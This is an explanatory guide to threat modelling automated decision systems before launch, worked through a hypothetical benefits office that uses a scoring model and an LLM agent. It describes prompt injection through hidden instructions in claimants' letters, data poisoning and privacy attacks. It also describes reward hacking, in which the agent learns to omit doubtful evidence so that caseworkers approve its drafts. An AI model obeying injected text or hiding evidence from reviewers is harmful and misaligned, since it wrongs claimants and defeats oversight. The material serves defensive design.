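# Threat modelling for automated decision systems before launch

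## What a threat model of a decision system is

A threat model is a written analysis of how a system could cause harm, made by the people building it while they can still change the design. The practice comes from computer security. *What is threat modeling?*, in the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. Because a representation can be a drawing or a description, a team can start before the software exists.

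An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, money or machines, with or without machine learning. Threat modelling suits such systems but needs a large adjustment, because security engineers mostly protect a system's owner and the data in it, whereas a decision system can do its worst damage to people who never touch it. A threat model that covers only losses to the organisation running the system leaves out most of what can go wrong. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) separates the "AI user", such as a loan officer, from the "AI impacted subject", such as the person applying for the loan. More plainly, a user is a person who interacts with the system, an affected person is someone it decides about, and the operator is the organisation that runs it and answers for its decisions.

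Suppose a city's benefits office uses a statistical model to score 100,000 claims each month for the chance that the city has overpaid the claimant. An agent then reads the documents that claimants have sent in and drafts notices demanding the money back. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps and can call tools such as databases or email, and this one runs on a language model. A caseworker approves each notice before it goes out. The office is the operator, the caseworker is a user, and the claimants are the affected people, most of whom will never know that a model scored them.

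### Four questions, and when to ask them

Threat modellers organise their work around four questions. Tufts University credits these to Adam Shostack's book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto adopted them in 2020.

To answer "What are we building?", the benefits office would describe the model, the agent, the caseworkers and the data passing between them. The description has to match the system as it really runs, and Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against relying on the tidier version in design documents. The answer to "What can go wrong?" is a list of threats. For each threat, the team answers "What will we do about it?" by choosing a control, which is a measure that makes the threat less likely, less harmful or easier to detect. Some risk usually remains after the controls are in place,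 and someone with authority has to accept or refuse this residual risk. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers the list as well as the controls, since a team can address every threat it wrote down and still have missed one that hurts people.

The answers go into a threat register, a written list of threats and failure modes, each with its cause, effect, controls, owner and status. According to the Manifesto, the list should inform decisions during design, development and testing, and after deployment. The Manifesto also warns against "admiration for the problem", meaning analysis that never reaches a practical fix.

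One reason to do this before launch is cost. People often recognise the harms of machine-learning systems only after the event, when repair is harder and more expensive, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). The point about expense comes from the engineering literature; the paper's own study, interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, did not measure it. In the benefits office, fixing a wrong rule about income before launch means changing a line in a specification. Six months after launch, the office may also have to trace every notice that relied on the rule, refund the money and answer the appeals.

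A threat model made the week before launch comes too late. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) says that probably the greatest criticism of this older form of the same work was how little it had improved designs. The Department blamed late analysis, and analysts who worked apart from the designers. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack made a similar complaint about Microsoft's guidance for machine learning. So many of its questions suited a final review, Shostack wrote, that readers might conclude a security adviser does the work at the end of a project.

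One weakness of an early analysis is that the designers have not yet settled many details. The Department dealt with this by starting with the whole system and extending the analysis to smaller parts as information arrived. Microsoft likewise advises teams to review the threat model often, and concedes that nobody can anticipate every misuse.

### Threat, failure mode and hazard

Rismani and colleagues found no agreed definitions of harm, failure and risk in writing on machine learning. A team making a register needs settled definitions, especially for three terms that are easy to confuse.

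A threat is a way in which someone or something could cause the system to do harm. For example, a fraudster might hide a sentence in an uploaded letter that tells the agent to report no overpayment, and the agent might obey. This is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that someone has placed in the material it reads. *The threats to our products*, by the Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), usefully separates the threat from the vulnerability, which is the weakness that makes the threat possible, and from the attack, which is the steps an intruder takes to exploit that weakness. It also defines a threat as a potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", so accidents count. The definition is still too narrow for this setting because it was written with harm to files, registry keys and data in transit in mind, while a threat to a benefits system may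 put somebody's rent at risk.

A failure mode is a specific way in which one part or step of the system can go wrong, with or without an attacker. For example, the agent reads a payslip covering two months and records the whole sum as one month's income. The cause is why the failure happened, and the effect is what follows from it.

A hazard, an idea from safety engineering, is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under bad but plausible conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of teaching slides on the STPA method, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case surroundings. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the same idea. In the benefits office, one hazard is that the city is collecting debts that claimants do not owe. A claimant with savings may object, wait and get the money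 back, but one with no savings and rent due on Friday may lose a home. The loss is the eviction, which depends partly on things outside the office's control. Under the handbook's guidance, which the Eclipse Foundation reproduces, a loss may involve surroundings that the operator controls only in part, and its description should not name a component or a cause.

Several failure modes can produce the same hazard, and a hazard can also arise when no part fails. If the office's rules let employers report wages three months late, the model can score the claims as specified, the agent can copy the recorded wages correctly, and the caseworker can follow the rules, but the city can still demand money from people who owe nothing. An analyst who checks each component for faults could easily miss this. STPA starts instead from the losses and from how the parts control and inform one another, which is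 why Rismani and colleagues treat it as a complement to failure analysis.

### From weapons and software to machine learning

Failure analysis is the older of the two traditions behind this work. Its main method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), is to take each part or step in turn and work out what would happen if it went wrong. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949, MIL-P-1629, and Lu and colleagues give the same origin. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1993), a guide prepared under a US defence contract, instead credits NASA, which was founded in 1958. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard names two predecessors, both from the 1970s. Barsalou's *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024) accepts 1949 but notes that writers disagree about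 both the year and the inventor. The 1949 date looks right, though the writers who give it wrote decades later.

The 1980 standard explicitly excluded software. Engineers had already tried the method on programs by then, but the security tradition developed largely independently. On 1 April 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg set out STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, from spoofing a user's identity to gaining privileges one should not have, for Microsoft's product teams to use during design. Their paper appeared in an internal company journal and was not public for more than a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The method spread sooner, and Infosecurity Magazine credits a 2004 book with making it popular.

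*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by a team from Microsoft and Harvard, brought the two traditions together by putting attacks and accidents into one catalogue. It listed eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to change a result, extract private data or steal the model. It also listed six unintentional failures, in which the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome without any adversary. The team reported that Microsoft then changed its development process so that every engineer building a machine-learning system had a threat model before putting it into production. This is the company's account of its own procedure, and it does not establish that the procedure prevented harm.

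Siva Kumar and colleagues judged that in seven of the eleven attacks in the catalogue, the attacker breaks no traditional rule about access. The attacker sends queries or data as any customer might. Shostack disputed their first example, an altered X-ray image that changes a diagnosis, because the attacker would need special privileges to put the image back into the hospital's records. This objection is a good one for X-rays but weaker for a benefits office, which invites claimants to upload documents, so a claimant can submit an altered payslip without special privileges.

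The merging has continued since. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "AI-FMEA" that puts hostile conditions in the same analysis as faults in data, models, tools, human organisation and governance.

### Four sources of harm

The 2019 division is a good start, but its two categories are too few for software that makes decisions about people. Organizing the search around four sources of harm works better.

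Someone may attack or misuse the system. That person can be an outsider, such as the fraudster with the doctored letter, or an insider, such as a caseworker who sends debt notices to a former partner out of spite. Access to training data is especially valuable to an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a medical dataset used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8 per cent, and the predicted dose changed by 75.06 per cent for half the patients.

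Harm also comes from failures with no attacker, including human ones. A database call may time out, or new claims may start to differ from the training data. If most of the agent's drafts are right, caseworkers may stop checking them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists this habit, "automation bias", among the human and organisational conditions that determine whether anyone catches a technical fault.

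A system can work exactly as designed and still wrong people. The largest gap in the 2019 work is its lack of attention to this kind of harm. Shostack was surprised to find so little about bias in Microsoft's documents. He thought "distributional shift", the catalogue's term for a system that meets conditions unlike those of its tests, was a poor prompt for finding bias, since training data can be representative and still carry a bias. Suppose the city's investigators have for years looked hardest at claimants with irregular working hours. They will have found more overpayments among those claimants, and the model will learn to score similar people higher. It may be accurate when tested on those old cases while one group receives far more than its share of demands, including mistaken ones. Microsoft's later guidance is better on this point and puts the reinforcement of bias alongside security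 failures.

Finally, the system may pursue a goal other than the one its operator intended. Siva Kumar and colleagues list a version of this, "reward hacking", among their unintended failures. In it, the system acts on the goal its designers stated, which differs from the one they had in mind. This deserves its own category because nothing has broken down. Say the office tunes its agent to maximise the share of drafts that caseworkers approve. Caseworkers send back drafts that mention doubtful evidence, so the agent learns to leave the doubts out. Approval rates rise as the human check weakens. Ordinary misreadings would err in both directions, but these omissions all favour sending the notice.

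Real events will fit more than one of these four categories, but it matters little which one a team picks, because the categories are there to make people look for threats in all four places. The Threat Modeling Manifesto cautions against paying too much attention to adversaries, a likely fault in a list that security engineers draw up alone.

### One entry in the register

The table shows a complete entry for the payslip error in the benefits office.

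| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Agent counts two months' pay as one |
| Source of harm | Failure with no attacker |
| Part of the system | The agent, at the step where it reads payslips |
| Cause | Some employers pay two months at once, and the agent's instructions do not mention pay periods |
| Failure mode | The agent records the whole sum as one month's income |
| Effect on this step | The draft notice gives an income twice the true figure |
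| Effect on the next step | The caseworker sees a complete, well-written draft and approves it |
| End effect | A claimant receives a demand for money they do not owe |
| Hazard | The city is collecting debts that claimants do not owe |
| Severity | High: at worst, a household without savings loses its home |
| Likelihood | 1 in 200 of the 2,000 notices a month, or 10 notices (invented figures) |
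| Detection | The caseworker compares the draft with the payslip, or the claimant objects |
| Controls | Software blocks any draft without pay-period dates; the caseworker confirms the dates; the office suspends collection during an objection |
| Residual risk | The team expects the controls to stop 8 of the 10, leaving 2 wrong notices a month (invented figures); the head of benefits has not yet accepted this |
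| Owner | Manager of the debt-notice team |
| Status | Open: engineers have built the block on drafts but not tested it |

Much of this format goes back to the Department of Defense's 1980 standard, which separates the failure mode from its cause, its means of detection and its "compensating provision", roughly the control in the table. The Department also traced each effect through three levels: the item itself, the next level up and the whole system. In this entry, the middle level shows that the error passes through the caseworker's approval, which the office considers a safeguard. The severity field also follows the Department's rule and records the worst potential consequence, even if it is not typical.

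*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's companion guide to the 2019 catalogue, uses a shorter format, typically consisting of a description, examples, mitigations, a parallel from traditional security and a severity rating. That is enough for a reference work on known attacks. The benefits office has work to finish before a launch date, so each entry in its threat model also needs a named owner and a current status.

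The cause needs its own field because the same failure mode can have different causes. A claimant's hostile former partner might upload a forged payslip that shows two months' pay as one month's. The software would find a pay period on the forgery and let the draft through, and the caseworker would confirm the false dates. The office should record this as a separate entry, under attacks, with a control that checks the payslip against the employer's records.

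## Describing the system before listing threats

Each entry in a threat register identifies the part of the system where the threat arises, so a team needs to agree on a list of parts before it looks for threats. Software teams commonly use a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data moving between them. Security engineers add trust boundaries, which mark where data or commands pass between parties with different rights or reliability. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, attribute the format's popularity partly to its simplicity, because people can help to draw a diagram without knowing any software engineering. In a benefits office, those people include the caseworkers, who may know better than the engineers how claims are actually processed.

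### Drawing the benefits office

The team starts with the claimants, the employers who report wages, and the supplier that hosts the agent's language model, because the office does not control what these outside parties send.

The next step is to list the seven processes, which change data or decide something: intake, scoring, drafting by the agent, approval by the caseworker, collection, appeals, and training of the scoring model. Approval is included because it is a step in the decision and can go wrong like any other, although many diagrams would show the caseworker as an outside party who uses the software.

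The office has four data stores. The claims database holds claims and wages, the document store holds uploaded files, and the case notes hold what the agent has written. The investigation records hold past cases, each labelled with whether the city had overpaid. The team asks who writes to and reads from each store, and the answers supply most of the flows in this table.

| Flow | From | To | What moves | Boundary crossed |
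|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Claimant | Intake | Claim forms, payslips, letters | Public |
| F2 | Employer | Intake | Wage reports | Public |
| F3 | Intake | Claims database and document store | Claim details, wages, uploaded files | None |
| F4 | Claims database | Scoring | 100,000 claims a month (invented figure) | None |
| F5 | Scoring | Agent | Claims with high scores | None |
| F6 | Claims database and document store | Agent | Wages and files for one claim | None |
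| F7 | Agent | Model supplier, and back | Prompts containing claimants' documents, and the model's replies | Supplier |
| F8 | Agent | Case notes, and back | Notes on earlier steps | None |
| F9 | Agent | Approval | Draft notice | Authority |
| F10 | Document store | Approval | Original documents, if the caseworker opens them | None |
| F11 | Approval | Collection | Approved notice | None |
| F12 | Collection | Claimant | Debt notice, then deductions from benefit | Public |
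| F13 | Claimant | Appeals | Objection and new evidence | Public |
| F14 | Appeals | Collection | Order to suspend or cancel a debt | None |
| F15 | Collection and appeals | Investigation records | Outcome of each notice | None |
| F16 | Investigation records | Training | Past cases with their labels | None |
| F17 | Training | Scoring | New version of the scoring model | None |

The team should write down what each boundary means, since Sion and colleagues found three conflicting uses of the symbol. Some analysts use it for a change in privilege, some for where they expect the attacker to be, and some for machines on the same network. In the benefits office, the public boundary marks where anyone can submit anything. At the supplier boundary, claimants' data passes to a company with its own rules. The authority boundary separates the agent's power to draft from the caseworker's power to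 approve.

A letter with a hidden instruction crosses the public boundary at F1 but does its damage at F6, where the table shows no boundary. Storing the letter does not make it safer. Sion and colleagues observe that the notation does not distinguish data that a program merely handles from data that it may execute as code. This distinction hardly exists for a language model because, as Microsoft points out, the model takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream. The team should therefore mark F6 as carrying outsiders' text.

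### What each decision does to a person

The diagram shows where a debt notice goes, but not how it affects the person who opens it. A second table covers the decisions.

| Decision | Effect on the claimant | Can the office undo it? | Who may overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring flags a claim | The office examines the claimant's documents | Yes, if it also removes the flag from its records | Caseworker |
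| Caseworker approves a notice | The claimant must pay or object | It can cancel the debt, but not a loan the claimant took out to pay it | Appeals officer |
| Office deducts money from benefit | The claimant has less to live on that month | It can refund the money, but not restore a lost home | Appeals officer |
| Appeals officer rejects an objection | The debt stands | Yes, by reopening the case | Court |

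An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* graded decisions by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". The scale is useful, but a team can easily apply it only to the office's file. The third column has to cover the claimant's situation too, because the office can cancel a notice in a minute and the claimant may still live with the consequences for years.

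The description of human review also needs detail. The 2021 version of the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* asks public bodies how much information a tool gives the decision maker, which decisions people take, and what training they need. For the benefits office, this detail matters most for F10, because if the caseworker can approve a draft without opening the payslip, the approval may rest entirely on the agent's account of it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on how officials' decisions are reviewed under administrative law, and breaks the process into technical and organisational elements to work out what records a reviewer needs. The benefits office would need a record of whether the caseworker opened the documents.

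Appeals enter at F13. The team should note the deadline, the ways a claimant can object, and whether collection stops while the appeal is pending. It should also note who reads the objection first, because if the agent summarises it for the appeals officer, the appeal depends on the software whose work the claimant is disputing. For the training data, the team should record who assigned each label and on what evidence.

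The next step is to write down what must always hold. *TRACE* (2026), a threat-modelling method for organisations spread over many sites and cloud services, calls these statements invariants and argues that older methods rarely force analysts to state them. Without them, severity ratings depend on how technical or recent a component looks instead of on what its failure would break. The office might adopt two invariants: no notice goes out until a caseworker has opened the documents behind it, and no deduction begins while an objection is open.

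### What to add for an agent

Engineers can draw the flows of an ordinary program from its code. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) observes that an agent's language model chooses the next step while it runs, so nobody knows the full set of flows beforehand. It is safer to draw every flow the agent's permissions allow. Suppose an engineer gave the agent a copy of a caseworker's database account to save time. The agent can then change wage records as well as read them, so the diagram needs a flow from the agent to the claims database even though nobody intends to use it.

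*Agent-Sentry* sorts tools by whether they read data that the operator fully controls, read data that outsiders can influence, or act on the world. In an email program, reading the contacts list is trusted, reading messages is untrusted, and sending or deleting a message is an action. The office owns the claims database, but employers and claimants supply much of its content, so the office should class the tool that reads it as untrusted.

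The description also has to cover memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists conversation history, intermediate results and working notes among the things an agent keeps between steps. The office has to specify whether the case notes at F8 start empty for each claim. If they don't, a sentence from one claimant's letter could affect a notice to someone else.

The agent's tools may also come from other companies. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a system for limiting the personal data that agents disclose, treats a tool's operator as a separate party with its own data policies, and notes that a single request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. The team should list each component's supplier, what data it receives and who can update it. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues that suppliers should release their own analyses, so that a buyer can judge the whole system from its parts and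 see what each designer left out of scope. For example, *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under set policies, assumes in its threat model that the application around the agent is trustworthy, so an office that built on this software would have to secure that application itself.

### Assumptions

The assumptions teams make to fill gaps in a diagram are the main weak point of the system description. Van Landuyt and Joosen's *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (2021) examined 640 such assumptions from 96 threat models of one system, a commercial service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students made 91 of the models and experts made five, all from the same diagram.

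Most of the assumptions, 58 per cent of the students' and 74 per cent of the experts', were used to exclude threats from the analysis. Most of the others were about why a threat was relevant or how urgent it was. Only about 30 per cent of all the assumptions included their effect on the list of threats. One was just "passwords are encrypted", so a later reader would have to guess which threats its writer had excluded.

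Teams have to exclude some threats, because applying STRIDE to every element of a diagram produces more than they can examine. The danger is that they exclude a threat for a false reason. One participant assumed that delivery reports held nothing useful to an attacker, although they reveal who has received and read a document. Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 6.5 per cent of the students' assumptions implausible, but 23 of the 91 students had made at least one implausible assumption. The students had at most two and a half hours, which may have encouraged them to exclude threats. Five experts are also too few for a firm comparison.

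The benefits office might well write down the assumption that claimants who do not owe the money will object. This lets the team cross off the threat that wrong debts go uncorrected. It also hides a threat to the scoring model, because at F15 the office records every unappealed notice as a confirmed overpayment. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 notices a month are wrong, and 20 of those claimants object and win (invented figures). The other 80 enter the investigation records with a false label, which makes 960 in a year. Many will probably concern people who had moved house, could not follow the notice or were afraid to argue with the office. The next version of the model learns to flag people like them, while managers mistake the low appeal rate for accuracy.

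Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the assumption and its effect, so that the team can reconsider the excluded threats if the assumption fails. They also describe Shostack's template, which adds the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask, and who is following it up. For this assumption, the office would list both excluded threats and make the head of appeals responsible. Before launch, caseworkers could re-examine a random sample of old notices that nobody had appealed.

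### Whether diagrams help

Experiments on diagrams have had mixed results, which seem to depend on the task. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) had 24 master's students analyse two applications, one with a diagram and one without. The questions were mostly factual, such as which connections a service makes and whether it encrypts them. Students averaged 6.75 points out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a gain of 41 per cent in about the same time. These diagrams included notes on security measures and links to the source code, which a workshop sketch would usually lack.

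Judging whether a proposed threat is real is a different task, and diagrams have not improved it. In a pilot reported in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024), 41 students each judged ten real threats and ten bogus ones. Students with only a written description accepted an average of 7.4 real threats and 3.1 bogus ones, while those who also had a diagram accepted 6.0 and 3.5. The groups were too small to show that diagrams do harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. Students who had advice from a language model but no diagram accepted more of both, 9.4 and 4.7. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current ones, so that result may no longer hold. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with 98 students in two countries, again found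 no significant effect on judgement when students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts.

One of the bogus threats in the pilot suggests a reason. In it, an outsider adds code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The threat was bogus because the project's owners can set rules that block such changes, but a standard data-flow diagram has no symbol for such rules. Teams should therefore write the controls beside each flow and note any that are missing. At F1 the office might write "no check that a payslip is genuine", and at F10 "nothing makes the caseworker open the documents".

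Each note should link to the code or procedure that supports it. In the experiment by Schneider and colleagues, students who used such links for most tasks scored 315 per cent higher on the evidence for their answers. However, students chose whether to use the links, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

Deciding early what most needs protection may also help. Tuma's *Finding security threats that matter* compared two methods at two automotive organisations, with 15 participants. Teams that analysed the system's assets and extended their diagram found no more threats than the other teams in the same time, but twice as many high-priority ones. They also worked through scenarios instead of going element by element, so the fuller diagram may not explain the difference. None of these experiments involved a system that decides about people.

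### Who takes part, and when to redraw

The office should hold its first drawing session before it signs a contract with the model supplier, while it can still change what crosses F7. Microsoft describes threat modelling as a responsibility shared by engineering, product and design. A benefits office also needs a caseworker, an appeals officer and someone who knows the claimants' side, such as a welfare adviser. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting affected groups where possible. The guide is about reviewing a system, but consultation is useful at this earlier stage too, since a claimant may be the first to mention that notices go to old addresses.

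Once the software runs, a second session compares the diagram with the real system. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006), in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security*, warned that informal diagrams may miss ways into the finished program. In the benefits office, one of these might be an old email address that still feeds the document store. A language model can draft the description from design documents, but *TRACE* cautions that careless use produces plausible but unsupported claims about the architecture. Someone has to trace each flow to code, a setting or a written procedure.

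The description will go out of date as the system changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to review their impact assessments on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) could not agree how often to update a risk model, but generally agreed that substantive new evidence should trigger an update regardless of schedule. For the benefits office, the triggers for updating the description include a new version of either model, an extra tool or wider permission for the agent, and a new type of document.

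Some triggers involve no change to the software. If managers raise a caseworker's load from 20 notices a day to 40 (invented figures), the caseworker may stop opening the documents, and every entry that relies on the human check needs review. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), on the security of agents, proposes measuring how quickly an organisation recognises that its earlier understanding no longer applies. The office could try this by giving the agent an extra permission in a test copy of the system and timing how long it takes someone to revisit the assumptions that depended on the earlier permissions.

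## Listing attacks by outsiders and insiders

Once the diagram exists, the team can work out how somebody might abuse each part of it. Attacks need a separate search from accidents because attackers do not act at random. A letter whose wording misleads the agent might turn up by chance once in a billion uploads, and engineers could reasonably ignore it. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for software developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, warns that an attacker can set up such rare conditions deliberately.

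Their article teaches Kohnfelder and Garg's STRIDE checklist. Microsoft at first asked its developers to look at a diagram and brainstorm. Shostack (2007) reported from his experience of teaching the method that brainstorming worked a lot better with some structure, but he gave no measurements.

### STRIDE, part by part

Each letter stands for a kind of threat that breaks a property a secure system should have. The last four columns show which parts of a data-flow diagram each threat applies to.

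| Threat | What the attacker does | Property it breaks | Outside party | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another person or program | Authentication | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Integrity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | ? | |
| Information disclosure | Exposes information to someone with no right to it | Confidentiality | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
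| Denial of service | Makes the system slow or unavailable | Availability | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | Authorisation | | Yes | | |

The question mark comes from a later version of the table in Shostack's 2014 book, which Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, reproduces. That cell was empty in the 2006 version. Repudiation matters for a store, such as a log, that holds the evidence of who did what.

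The benefits office has three outside parties, seven processes, four data stores and 17 flows. The table therefore gives the team 6 + 42 + 12 + 51 = 111 combinations, or 115 with the question marks. Many will reveal no threat. Hernan and colleagues let analysts merge similar parts inside the same trust boundary, and advise spending the most effort on the most exposed flows. They say analysts should still check internal flows, because a database the analyst assumed was on the same machine may be elsewhere. They also discourage arguing over a threat's category.

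The agent is a process, so all six threats apply to it.

| Threat | What could happen | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program puts a draft in the caseworkers' queue as if the agent had written it | The queue accepts drafts only from the agent's own account |
| Tampering | An engineer changes the agent's standing instructions so that it overlooks a relative's wages | A second engineer approves every change to the instructions |
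| Repudiation | A caseworker raises the sum in a draft and later blames the agent | The office stores the agent's draft and the caseworker's edits separately |
| Information disclosure | A claimant's letter gets the agent to include a neighbour's wages in a notice | The agent can open only the files for the current claim |
| Denial of service | Someone submits so many long documents that the agent cannot finish the month's claims | Intake limits the length and number of uploads |
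| Elevation of privilege | A hidden instruction in a letter leads the agent to change a wage record | The agent's database account can read records but not change them |

Prompt injection appears twice, under disclosure and under privilege. The office should keep both entries, since the two harms need different controls.

The investigation records are a data store, so their list is shorter. An investigator could tamper with them by marking a friend's case "no overpayment". A staff member could look up whether a neighbour once owed the city money. Somebody could delete or lock the records just before training, which would leave the office running an old scoring model. The question mark for repudiation becomes a yes here, because the records are also the evidence of who assigned each label. Unless the store keeps a history that staff cannot edit, the investigator can deny having changed anything.

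Microsoft's handbook on the method also supplies a tree of typical threats for each combination, 12 trees in all. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe how analysts work through them in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, though the 57 students in their study still overlooked many threats. The trees can help analysts remember attacks that are familiar but easy to forget. In the 2006 article's example, a company collects sales figures from its staff, and the analyst uses a tree to recall that somebody could send the same valid message twice. A salesperson competing for a holiday might do this to double their sales. In the benefits office, an employer's wage report that arrives twice could double a claimant's recorded income.

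### People who already have access

STRIDE groups threats by what happens to the system, so a team can complete it without discussing who would carry them out. In *MATRA*, a threat-modelling method for agents (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), the analyst starts with a list of possible attackers adapted from US government guidance and keeps those with a credible motive and a way in. The list includes outsiders, insiders, insiders with special privileges, suppliers, partners, customers, competitors and states.

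The benefits office would probably keep claimants, employers, people with a grudge against a claimant, caseworkers, its own engineers and the model supplier's staff on its list of possible attackers. It might drop foreign states, but should record why. Hernan and colleagues caution against dismissing a threat because nobody doing the analysis can imagine wanting the data.

STRIDE handles insiders poorly because most of its definitions involve someone acting without permission. A caseworker who sends debt notices to a former partner out of spite logs in under their own name, edits only the fields that caseworkers may edit, and gains no new powers. Only repudiation comes close to covering this, and it concerns the evidence afterwards. The team therefore has to go through the staff roles separately and work out what harm each could do with the rights the job requires. For caseworkers, the office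 could allocate cases at random, block staff from opening the files of people they know, and require a second approval for any notice that did not come through the normal queue.

### What STRIDE misses in machine learning

According to the 2019 catalogue of machine-learning failures, many attacks by outsiders on a model also break no rule about access. Three of these matter most for the benefits office.

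An attacker can poison the training data so that the model makes mistakes on later cases. Suppose a fraud ring controls several claims and wins its appeals with forged evidence. Its cases enter the investigation records as "no overpayment", and the next version of the model learns that similar claims are safe. The ring doesn't need to tamper with the store, because officials who believe the evidence submit the false labels by the approved route. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that someone has compromised both their training data and its provider. Their review questions include how a team would know if its data were poisoned. The office could look for poisoning by comparing the labels from each month, district and employer with earlier ones, and could keep old versions of the model to return to.

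An attacker can also craft an input that the model will misclassify. A claimant who learns which details raise the score could write a false claim that avoids them, with every field in the correct format and within the normal range. Marshall and colleagues compare the more serious versions of this attack to elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains control over what the model decides. An engineer going through STRIDE would be unlikely to think of it under that heading. Exact scores are also worth protecting, because claimants who were told theirs could change a claim a little at a time and watch the effect.

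The third attack extracts private information from the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training data. For many models this would reveal little, but the office trains its model on past investigations, so membership alone shows that the city once investigated that person. Marshall and colleagues class membership inference as a privacy issue and leave the response to privacy staff. In a small office, neither the security engineer nor the privacy officer might then write the entry. In model inversion, a related attack, the attacker reconstructs private details from the training data by searching for the inputs that produce the model's highest confidence scores.

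*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) adapts the checklist to these attacks. Its method, STRIDE-AI, keeps the six threats but changes what they apply to and what the properties mean. The analyst lists everything a model's makers produce or use, from the requirements and raw data to the labels, training settings and finished model. The analyst then uses failure mode and effects analysis to find how each item could fail, and matches the failures to properties and threats.

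STRIDE-AI redefines security properties to cover attacks that the usual definitions miss. Availability usually means that a system is running, but in STRIDE-AI it means that the model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise. Poisoning that ruins a model therefore counts as denial of service even if the server never stops. Confidentiality means that using the model reveals nothing except its input and output.

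Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality precisely for training data. Let *F* be the model trained on the original data. Replace one record, *e*, with a random record and train again to get a second model, *F′*. The training set is confidential if someone observing *F* can infer no more about *e* than someone observing *F′*. In the benefits office, *e* might be the record of one person's past investigation. Few useful models could meet this standard exactly, because each record has some influence on training. Differential privacy, which Marshall and colleagues suggest as a defence against membership inference, limits that influence.

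Mauri and Damiani tried the method on software that predicts equipment faults for a solar-power company. Devices at the power stations sign each reading, so an outsider cannot easily insert false ones. But the company adds the labels later on its own platform, and the signature does not stop anyone from changing a label there. The benefits office has the same gap. It could check every wage report at intake and still train on a false label that entered at F15, when collection and appeals record the outcome of a notice.

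STRIDE-AI is supported by only this one worked case, which shows that an analyst can apply the method but not that it finds more threats than the original STRIDE. Some of its definitions suit a closed industrial system better than a public office. For instance, authorisation means that only authorised parties can present inputs to the model, but a benefits office has to accept documents from anyone who makes a claim.

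### Catalogues of known attacks

Once a team has worked through its own diagram, it can check its list of attacks against published catalogues. The order matters because a team that starts with a catalogue may look only for the attacks in it.

The broadest of these catalogues is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides attacks between predictive AI, such as the scoring model, and generative AI, such as the model behind the agent, so the benefits office needs both halves. Each half groups attacks by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy, and has a further group for supply-chain attacks. The generative half also has a group for misuse. Indirect prompt injection, which a claimant's letter could carry, appears under all three types of damage. One letter could stop the agent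 from working, alter its draft or make it disclose someone's data, so the office should check that its register covers all three.

The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, which would make useful extra fields in the register. It leaves out flaws that cause trouble without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. The March 2025 edition is still current. NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues lists an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so a team should check the index against the chapters before copying it.

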